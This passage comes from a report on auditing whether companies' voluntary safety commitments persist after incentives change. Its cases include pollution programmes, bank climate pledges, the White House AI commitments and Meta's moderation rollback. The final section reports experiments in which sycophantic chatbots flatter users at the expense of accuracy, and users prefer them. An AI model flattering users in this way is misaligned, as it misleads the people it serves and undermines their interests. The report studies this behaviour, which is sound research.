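The differences between the three figures are small enough to be due to chance. All three are measured from the same baseline, so they show a gap that lasted rather than one that kept growing, although the paper's abstract describes the later figures as additional reductions.

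Other estimates by Hoang and colleagues vary widely with the method used. One puts the reduction at 66% during the programme and above 90% afterwards. It assumes that a company's emissions had no bearing on whether it was among the first 600 the EPA invited. Hoang and colleagues say the EPA chose those companies by their ranking in Fortune magazine, but Vidovic and Khanna say it chose the ones with the highest releases. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the assumption fails and the 90% figure deserves no weight. Another method found much smaller effects but failed a standard check of its assumptions. A lasting reduction of about 30% is the most believable of these results, but it is far from settled.

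The cuts probably outlasted the programme partly for technical reasons. A factory that has redesigned a process to avoid a solvent has little reason to change it back. During the programme, participating plants adopted on average about 0.6 more pollution-prevention measures than other plants. This difference shrank afterwards, as we would expect if companies lost interest in making further changes but kept the ones they had already made.

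The reporting law probably helped too, because plants still had to publish their emissions every year. Nobody measured what going back would have cost or saved. In this report's terms, the cuts were robust to the loss of EPA recognition while the reporting law stayed in force. We don't know whether they would have lasted if keeping them had been expensive. Software is also usually much easier to change back than machinery.

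### Who was watching

Griffiths and colleagues found mixed results when they reviewed other American programmes. Participants in the federal Climate Wise programme improved at first, but the gains disappeared after one to two years. Ski resorts in the Sustainable Slopes programme did no better than other resorts in its first five years. Companies that joined the government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry increased their emissions, while those outside it reduced theirs. But metal-finishing companies in the Strategic Goals Program, which started no better than their competitors, did better in later years. The threat of regulation helped to explain the reductions by both these participants and their competitors.

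A programme in Ohio gives clearer evidence about that threat. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to join Tox-Minus and set their own targets. Of these, 44 accepted, along with nine plants that had not been invited. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined, so the regulator's invitation apparently mattered more than the decision to take part. Reporting also fell off quickly, from all 53 participants for the first progress report to 42 for the second.

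Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through.

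The rule that a company keeps a measure while c ≤ v + p may explain this. Regular inspections keep p, the expected penalty, high for as long as they continue. A specific threat may raise p only until the company makes its promise and the regulator moves on. A company that volunteers without a threat is also more likely to have a high v.

The nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can reduce risk when a regulator can enforce it. King and Lenox cite research crediting the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes share features including pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and impartial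 evaluation, often by third parties. Responsible Care eventually added outside audits.

### The banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a recent example of a pledge that ended after a change in politics. Banks founded it in 2021 under a United Nations programme, promising to align their lending and investments with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members. According to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), members began leaving after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in late 2024. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that the remaining members had voted to close it.

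Explanations for the alliance's end differ. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) mentions allegations by some US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust rules, which would have turned a source of good publicity into a legal risk. The alliance's leaders presented the change more positively in a statement from UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it, saying that publishing guidance without members was the best way to keep supporting banks and encouraging banks to remain "steadfast" in their commitments.

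Asset managers followed a similar course. Their alliance suspended operations in January 2025 and, when it returned in October, no longer required members to commit to net zero by 2050. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes the alliance's explanation that the change reflected "jurisdictional realities".

The banks may never have made an improvement that could be lost, so they are not a clear case of one that collapsed when the incentive did. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez used records of bank lending in 19 European countries. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were the most likely to make climate commitments. Making one raised a bank's rating for environmental and social conduct. A later version of the paper found that committed banks neither reduced the supply of credit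 to the sectors they had targeted nor lent more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to cut emissions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

The evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) draws on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported stronger green practices than those that hadn't, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. Greener banks may have been more likely to sign in the first place, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that every signature is empty.

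An auditor who counts only broken or abandoned pledges will misjudge both 33/50 and the banks' alliance, because a pledge and the conduct it promises can last for quite different lengths of time. The EPA closed 33/50 after four years, but the lower emissions apparently lasted for at least another 18. The banks' alliance also lasted about four years, and the European data suggest that its closure made little difference because it had achieved little to begin with.

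### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft. Apple signed a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024.

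The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for this, with 11 companies at zero. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, which cannot be right. None of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average could be at most 20.8%.)

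The scores measure what companies had disclosed by one date, so the 52% is not the chance that an AI company keeps its word. A company might protect its weights well but score low because it withholds details that would help an attacker. But some companies earned points for marking AI-generated images and audio because they made no products that generate either.

Companies also did best where compliance probably required the least sacrifice. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which is a form of advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Vague wording reduced the sacrifice further. A year after the first signings, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that several companies offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded important problems with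 the models themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even such a scheme arguably met the commitment.

Measuring persistence would require scoring the same indicators again and calculating

retention = indicators met at both dates ÷ indicators met at the first date.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30. If it still met 20 of those 25 two years later, its retention would be 80%, regardless of any new measures it had added. The end of 2024 makes a good first date because the administration that had obtained the promises left office three weeks later. The outside review of AI companies' safety protocols reported in July 2026 is more direct evidence of change over time. But its finding that some protocols had weakened can't be used as a base rate, because it doesn't give the share that survived.

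### What could be wrong with the record

Companies choose whether to join, which can bias the results in either direction. In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a rate based on early signers would be too optimistic for the rest. In the chemical industry, the heaviest polluters were the most eager to join, and among European banks, the most eager were those that lent to the heaviest polluters. King and Lenox found that poor performers generally improved faster, perhaps because they had easier cuts left to make, so it is all the more disappointing that members did not improve faster than everyone else.

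News coverage adds another bias, because the closure of an alliance is more likely to be reported than a bank keeping its lending target. This is a reason to rely on studies that follow every participant, as most of the pollution studies try to do, rather than on memorable failures.

The most serious objection is that these studies mainly measure whether joining a programme changed behaviour, while an auditor wants to know whether an improvement will last. An improvement that a company would have made without a pledge might last very well. The chemical industry's emissions fell by nearly half whether or not companies had joined Responsible Care, and nothing in the studies suggests they rose again. The record is therefore a better guide to whether a pledge will change behaviour than to whether an improvement the auditor has already measured will last.

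### A starting estimate

A rough count is better than a guess. This one treats a programme as a success if its members did better than others and were still doing so in the last years studied.

| Programme | Members compared with others | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No better, possibly worse | No |
| 33/50 | Disputed, but probably better, and still so in 2013 | Yes |
| Climate Wise | Better for one to two years | No |
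| Climate Challenge (US Department of Energy) | No better, possibly worse | No |
| Greenhouse gas registry | Worse | No |
| Sustainable Slopes | No different | No |
| Strategic Goals Program | Better in later years | Yes |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | No measured difference in European lending by committed banks | No |

That makes two successes out of eight. With so few cases, a standard correction is to add one success and one failure, which amounts to assuming beforehand that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely:

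(2 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 30%.

On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 10% and 55%.

The estimate depends on which programs are on the list and how each is counted. If Vidovic and Khanna are right and 33/50 counts as a failure, the estimate falls to 20%. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is not on the list because the reviews report that it reduced pollution but not whether the reduction lasted. Counting it as a success would raise the estimate to 36%. Green Lights, which encouraged companies to install efficient lighting, is not on the list because lower electricity bills gave companies a reason to keep the lighting anyway.

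Robustness requires that members keep an improvement at a known cost, and none of these studies established that. This justifies a starting estimate somewhat below 30%, and 25% is defensible. The auditor should repeat the calculation with 10% and 50% to see whether the verdict changes. The 10% figure suits a promise with no measured change behind it, while 50% suits an improvement that the auditor has already confirmed against a comparison group. Only three programmes in the table showed such an improvement, and it lasted in two of them, which is too little evidence to justify starting above 50%.

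Within that range, the record suggests which way to lean:

| Feature of the case | Direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check the results and can trigger a penalty | Up | Nuclear power |
| Regulators inspect the company and its competitors closely | Up | Short and Toffel |
| Undoing the change would be slow or expensive | Up | 33/50, probably |
| The company promised only after an explicit threat | Down | Short and Toffel |
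| The company has a poor record of compliance | Down | Short and Toffel |
| The promise names activities but no result, or is vague | Down | Responsible Care, White House commitments |

None of the studies gives a likelihood ratio for these features in AI companies, so the auditor has to judge how large each adjustment should be. Several of these features also overlap, since a closely inspected company is more likely to have outsiders checking its results. An auditor who raises the starting estimate because of an outside inspector should not count the inspector again later as new evidence.

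## Comparing behaviour before and after the incentive changed

The most useful evidence for revising a starting estimate of about 25% comes from times when a safety improvement stopped paying. Auditors can't end a lawsuit or drive away advertisers to see how a company reacts, but they can look for a natural experiment, which is a change that lets researchers study cause and effect even though they didn't arrange it.

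### Setting up the comparison

The auditor should date the change in incentive from evidence that is independent of the company's behaviour, such as a court ruling or an election result. An auditor who starts from a jump in the harm data and then searches for an event near it will nearly always find one. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists 399 policy announcements by Facebook and Meta between 2016 and early 2025, or about one every eight days.

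The auditor should also choose the outcome and the period before seeing any results. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported an Anti-Defamation League count of antisemitic Facebook comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress. These averaged 6.5 a day until 4 February 2025 and 29.9 a day afterwards. Meta had announced looser moderation on 7 January, four weeks before the date the League used to split the count, so that date needs explaining. The comparison is fair if the League chose 4 February because the new rules took effect then, but if it chose the date because the comments jumped, the choice exaggerates the increase.

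The hardest part is usually finding a comparison group that is exposed to the same news, seasons and fashions as the group under study but unaffected by the change in incentive.

Suppose a platform limits the spread of false health posts in the United States and Canada while it faces an American lawsuit over them. A court dismisses the lawsuit on 1 March. The auditor measures how many of every 10,000 views went to false health posts in the six months on either side. These figures are invented:

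| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Canada | 18 | 23 | +5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +7 |

The first subtraction, 32 − 20 = 12, compares the United States with itself, so permanent differences between the countries don't affect it. But the 12 also includes the effects of everything else that happened that year, such as a bad flu season that got people talking about remedies. The second subtraction, 23 − 18 = 5, estimates how much the figure would have risen anyway. The third, 12 − 5 = 7, is the estimated effect of ending the lawsuit. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

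This comparison assumes that the American figure would also have risen by 5 without the court's decision. Nobody can observe that, but the auditor can check whether the two countries' figures moved in parallel in earlier years. The auditor can also repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened, to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

The method fails if the change reaches the comparison group. The same engineers may run the ranking formula in both countries and relax it in both. If 3 of Canada's 5 extra views came from the relaxed formula, only 2 would have happened anyway, and the true American effect is 12 − 2 = 10 rather than the 7 the auditor calculated.

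A result near zero would be encouraging only if the measure was still costing the platform something after the lawsuit ended.

Talaga and colleagues applied the method to a real change. In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show people less news and politics, and by July 2022 it had extended the policy to users worldwide. The researchers compared 40 American news organisations with 21 pages unconnected with news, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Because some pages are far more popular than others, they used ratios instead of subtractions:

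effect = (news reactions after ÷ news reactions before) ÷ (other reactions after ÷ other reactions before).

Before 2021, the two groups had moved roughly in parallel. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions per news post fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. News posts therefore drew roughly an eighth (0.22 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.12) of the reactions they would have drawn if they had followed the same trend as the other pages.

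The end of the policy is harder to interpret. Average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193 around the end of 2024, and the increase went to low- and medium-quality outlets. But Talaga and colleagues place the turning point between 11 November and 12 January, so the rise may have started with Donald Trump's election rather than Meta's announcement on 7 January. Their data stop five weeks after that announcement. When they compared news with the other pages, only two falls, in 2022 and 2023, were statistically significant.

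### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Elections suit this kind of study because everyone knows their dates years ahead. Facebook spent months preparing "break glass" measures in case Americans disputed the result of the 2020 presidential election. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes one of them. Facebook secretly scored news publishers on the quality of their journalism, and the score normally had little influence on ranking. Several days after the vote, as false stories about miscounted ballots spread widely, Zuckerberg agreed to give the score more weight. Large news organisations such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so.

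Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 emergency changes. Using Meta's data on views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. The fall is relative, so a share of 10% would have dropped to 7.6%.

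The 24% comes from a comparison over time with no control group, so a surge of false stories around the election could have distorted it. Bagchi and colleagues got similar results with a second set of ratings, so the fall probably doesn't depend on one organisation's opinion of which outlets are trustworthy. Talaga and colleagues also cite a study of 1.3 million Americans' web browsing, which found that the November change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from month to month. The measures probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much.

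Accounts differ on why Facebook ended them. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of its work on harmful content, told reporters that November, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said the company would learn from the changes even if it reversed them. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Some claimed in internal documents and interviews that the company removed the safeguards for the sake of growth, according to Bagchi and colleagues, who cite a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

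Both accounts could be true. A company may plan to end a measure after an election because it expects that keeping it longer would hurt the business too much. Growth did influence related decisions. In an experiment that month, Facebook demoted posts that users were likely to consider "bad for the world", and people opened the app less often. The team then tried a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

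Facebook could reasonably argue that a blunt measure favouring big publishers may be justified for a few dangerous weeks but unfair to small publishers for the rest of the year. If that was why it ended the measures, it would probably have tied their end to a fall in the danger. An auditor should therefore ask to see the conditions for switching them off and check whether they mentioned the amount of false content, the date, or the number of visits.

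The stated plan also affects how far the reversal should lower the estimated probability that the improvement is robust. The invented probabilities used earlier for a company that drops a measure at a cost were 0.1 if the improvement is robust and 0.8 if it is incentive-contingent. With these, a starting estimate of 25% falls to 4%. But if the company had always called the measure temporary, it might have ended it even if it cared a great deal about the harm. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the estimate falls only to 16%.

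### What the measures did to a study in *Science*

The emergency changes also complicated a randomised experiment on Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a feed in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept Facebook's ranked feed. They reported in *Science* that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

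But Facebook changed the ranked feed halfway through. The lower share of untrustworthy news that Bagchi and colleagues found began on 3 November and so overlaps with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, which makes the ranked feed 59.1. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24% on 51 of the 91 days, they reduced its average by about 13.5%. Without them it would have been

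59.1 ÷ 0.865 = 68.3.

The usual ranked feed would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 40.9% less. Even if the full 24% applied throughout the experiment, it would still have shown 22% less. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently and other causes may account for part of the 24%.

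Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have differed if they had compared Facebook's usual ranking system with a different alternative. This answers only part of the criticism, because the usual system itself changed. A better defence is that random assignment still gives a valid comparison between the chronological feed and the feed Facebook actually ran in those three months, but it is a mistake to apply the result to an ordinary year.

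Facebook had no obligation to register its changes in advance, as the researchers had done with their plans. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform could in principle improve its algorithm while researchers are watching and then change it back. They don't allege that Facebook did so. An auditor can guard against this by requiring a dated log of every significant ranking change, including those in the control group.

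### YouTube and X

Several platforms loosened their moderation after 2022. The cases are quite different from each other, which makes them less convenient as a set of natural experiments than they look.

YouTube began removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election that December. In June 2023 it announced that it would stop, saying that removing them could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. Pressure from a Trump administration can't explain this decision, because Trump was out of office and wouldn't win another election for 17 months. But Republicans in Congress were already investigating platforms' moderation, and another presidential campaign was beginning.

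In September 2025, with Trump back in power, YouTube's owner told a congressional committee that creators banned under old rules on elections and COVID-19 could apply to return. That month, YouTube also agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. The settlement is much easier to attribute to political pressure than the offer to banned creators.

YouTube's published statistics don't help much in measuring the effect of either change. They estimate the share of views that go to videos that break its current rules, so when YouTube drops a rule, videos that broke only that rule are no longer counted.

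At Twitter, now X, the owner changed as well as the incentive. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and believed that it had been moderating too much. Because v changed on the same day as many of the policies, comparing behaviour before and after the sale can't show what the old management would have done under pressure. Musk's response to the advertisers who left is more informative. X kept most of its looser policies while losing revenue, which suggests that Musk was willing to pay for them and that convictions can make a reduction in moderation robust too.

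The safety improvement may also have been smaller before the sale than people remember. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) studied five months of Twitter's enforcement, beginning about a month before the old moderation team was replaced. Even in that first month, Twitter did not promptly remove the most obvious violent hate speech. Excluding accounts that Musk reinstated did not change the estimates. An auditor should confirm that users had an improvement before blaming its loss on a change of incentive.

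### Meta's change in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would replace independent fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. It also allowed more kinds of statement about immigration, gender and sexual orientation. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Meta would keep using automated systems to look for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less serious ones, it would generally wait for users to complain.

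Meta publishes an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules, as a share of all views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, up from 0.06–0.07% in the last quarter of 2024, and said that most other categories had hardly changed. Violent and graphic content rose more, and went on rising:

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
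|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content; work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q2 2025 | Higher than in Q1 | Changes to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but it would be wrong to attribute all of that to the new policy. The strongest evidence is Meta's admission in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that its own changes had increased violent content, since Meta had no reason to invent this. Meta said it had taken steps to limit the increase.

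According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), better-trained reviewers labelled the samples differently that quarter, which raised the estimates for several categories. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help with the measurement from the next edition. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), may therefore differ from those of 2024 partly because different reviewers and software produced them.

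Changes to the rules distort the figures in the opposite direction. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that a looser rule produces fewer violations even if people post the same things. This weakens Meta's statement, quoted in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, that hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. The bullying figure has also always been narrow because, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without context.

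An auditor with access to the company could solve much of this problem with little effort. Reviewers would take random samples of views from late 2024 and from 2026, mix them together, and label them all under the rules of December 2024. Any remaining difference between the two periods could not come from new rules or new training.

Meta said it made the change because it had been removing too much. It estimated in December 2024 that 10–20% of removals might be mistakes, and by mid-2025 it reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, which benefited the people whose posts stayed up. But a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Ynetnews reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. The share of removals that were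 correct is a better test. Meta put it above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, while the December estimate implies 80–90%. If the figures are comparable, accuracy improved only modestly.

### Counting threats from outside

Outsiders have tried to measure the effect without relying on Meta's definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 in the six months before January 2025 to 7,600 in the six months after.

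The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by these totals changes the picture:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | +322% | +66% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | +335% | +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | +154% | 0% |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | +225% | +28% |

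A member of Congress who receives four times as many threats is worse off, however many comments they receive in total. But an auditor studying moderation needs to know what share of comments are abusive, and the share that were bullying did not change. Comments increased partly because Meta separately decided to recommend more political content, and perhaps partly because a combative presidency had begun. The study has no comparison group, such as comments to the same politicians on another platform, so it cannot separate these causes from weaker moderation.

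The researchers checked the classifications by hand and reported an accuracy of about 79%. This figure presumably describes the comments the models flagged, because with a 21% error rate across all 8 million comments, errors would have far outnumbered the real cases in the totals. The rises in threats and hateful conduct are worryingly large, but moderation alone probably can't account for them.

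### Can Europe serve as the comparison group?

Europe can't fill the role of Canada in the invented example for most of Meta's January 2025 changes, even though Meta kept its fact-checking partnerships in the European Union.

The changes reached Europe too, because Meta rewrote its rules on hateful content for its platforms in general. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that Malcolm Byrne, an Irish politician, said Facebook had rejected every report of hate speech he had made in the year since the change. One politician's experience is weak evidence of how much enforcement changed, but it suggests that subtracting the European trend could remove part of the effect.

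Large platforms also had a separate incentive in Europe, where regulators can fine them under the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta faced a case under the act during part of this period. According to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company settled by agreeing to make illegal content easier to report. If moderation held up better in Europe than in the United States, the threat of a fine would explain some of the difference.

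The data are also an obstacle. Meta's quarterly summaries do not give separate rates for Europe and the United States. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes a public database to which large platforms must report their moderation actions in the EU, but the number of actions does not measure harm. Removals could fall because people post less abuse or because the company has stopped looking for it. The 79% fall in GCN's headline is ambiguous for the same reason.

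Europe is more useful for studying fact-checking alone. An auditor could take false posts that the same organisation had debunked in both America and Europe, and compare the share that carried a correction before and after Meta ended the American programme. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) provides one of the four shares needed, the American one after the change. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 carried a note from users, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as under the old programme, and that its notes are newer than X's. The low share and the higher daily total can both be true if users prefer to correct different posts from those that professionals choose. Which measure is better depends on the harm in the original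 claim, which is another reason to decide what outcome to measure before making the comparison.

Even this comparison may soon be impossible. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for late 2025 describes the European partnerships as continuing, but notes that the company is still reviewing its European practices in light of the January announcement.

Other data is already updated less often or not at all. Bagchi and colleagues note that Facebook has not updated the data behind their 2020 analysis since 2022, so nobody can repeat the analysis for the 2024 election. In 2026, Meta switched from publishing its reports quarterly to twice a year, citing the timing of EU requirements, although it still gives figures for each quarter. An auditor should save copies of data and definitions while they are available.

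### How advertisers' pressure weakened

Advertiser pressure may have been the main reason platforms moderated content, but it didn't end on a single date that an auditor could use to compare behaviour before and after. According to Ynetnews, the threat of boycotts, together with regulation, pushed platforms to build automated moderation between 2017 and 2024. The boycott threat then faded in stages, from the closure of advertisers' joint alliance in 2024 to the later FTC orders against the biggest agencies.

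Less visibly, platforms now offer advertisers protection that does nothing for users. Meta's disinformation report describes controls that let a brand keep its ads away from certain kinds of content. People still see that content, but the brand no longer has a strong reason to complain. According to the report, Meta is also not seeking further accreditation of its own from the Media Rating Council, an industry body that audits advertising measurements, though another industry group still audits its brand safety practices.

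Because the pressure declined over several years, comparing behaviour before and after January 2025 cannot isolate the effect of that decline. By then companies may already have expected advertisers to stay. The auditor should instead compare individual products or countries that depend on advertising to different degrees, or look for a case where a large advertiser left on a known date.

### Political pressure, cost and changes of mind

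Meta had several incentives at once in January 2025. Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a reason for the new policy. Huo and Bond of NPR noted that Meta faced an FTC lawsuit and appointed Dana White, an ally of Trump, to its board in the same week. Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia, told Ortutay that the change would win favour with the new administration and reduce the cost of moderation. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* gives two more motives, fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with high error rates.

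An auditor who mistakes political pressure for ordinary commercial pressure will misjudge a company's values. Suppose keeping a measure costs $10 million a year and v + p is $14 million, so the company keeps it. If a hostile government then creates a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty for keeping the measure, the expected cost rises by $20 million to $30 million, and the company drops the measure. An auditor who thinks the cost was still $10 million will conclude that v + p is below $10 million, when it is still $14 million. A report on the improvement should say that it failed a much harder test than the loss of a few customers.

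A company may also sincerely conclude that a measure was a mistake. PBS reported Meta's explanation that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and that they ended up checking too much content. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed parts of the announcement, and people with no financial stake in Meta have long held similar views. If Meta came to believe that its moderation was doing more harm than good, we would learn very little from the reversal about whether the company would pay to prevent a harm it recognised.

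The timing makes a genuine change of mind less likely but doesn't rule it out. Zuckerberg publicly defended using independent fact-checkers in 2019. Maarten Schenk, whose organisation checked facts for Meta in the United States, told Huo and Bond that the company had never complained of bias in all their years of working together. A genuine change of mind would probably have left some trace before the election, such as an internal study of fact-checkers' errors or a proposal to reform the programme. An auditor should ask for such documents dated before November 2024.

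Meta's next moves outside the United States may provide a better test. In September 2026 it announced trials of user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta had suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. If Meta ends fact-checking even where local governments want it to continue, fear of those governments cannot be the reason. Conviction would become a more likely explanation, but so would a wish to save money or please Washington. To distinguish these motives, the auditor would need to know what fact-checking costs in each country and whether Meta would still replace it if the notes cost more.

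## Measuring one behaviour repeatedly: flattery in chatbots

Meta supplied most of the figures on its own moderation, and it also wrote the rules and trained the reviewers that those figures depended on. An auditor has more freedom with chatbots, because anyone can ask each new version the same questions and compare the answers. If the company's incentives change between versions, these comparisons become small natural experiments on one behaviour.

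Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It suits this kind of test because a company's incentive to reduce it can change. People often like flattery, so reducing it can make them use the chatbot less. But they also complain when it becomes blatant, and then reducing it benefits the company. In the rule c ≤ v + p, the cost of keeping a chatbot honest (c) may therefore be positive one month and negative the next. An auditor can learn about the company's own concern (v) from low sycophancy only in the months when c is positive.

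### Whether people prefer to be flattered

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to make amends. A later version of the work, with 2,405 participants, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that its results were in the same direction.

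These figures probably overstate what a company would lose by making its chatbot neutral. Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the clear favourite, chosen by 54.6% of people compared with the third expected by chance, though about 45% chose one of the other two. People who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

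In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that users tired of flattery. People who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over time. But the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial didn't test whether people would choose to return to the sycophantic chatbot more often.

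Two other experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots already flatter people enough to please them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They liked the agreeing version more and were keener to use it again, but those who got the challenging version felt they had learned more. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the agreeing one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people respected and trusted an "objective" version less than the ordinary one and were less satisfied with it. But they talked to the objective version for just as long, averaging 3.6 exchanges against 3.3 for the most flattering version.

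Nearly all of this evidence concerns ratings and intentions. People who rate themselves 13% more likely to return may not make 13% more visits. None of these experiments measured subscriptions.

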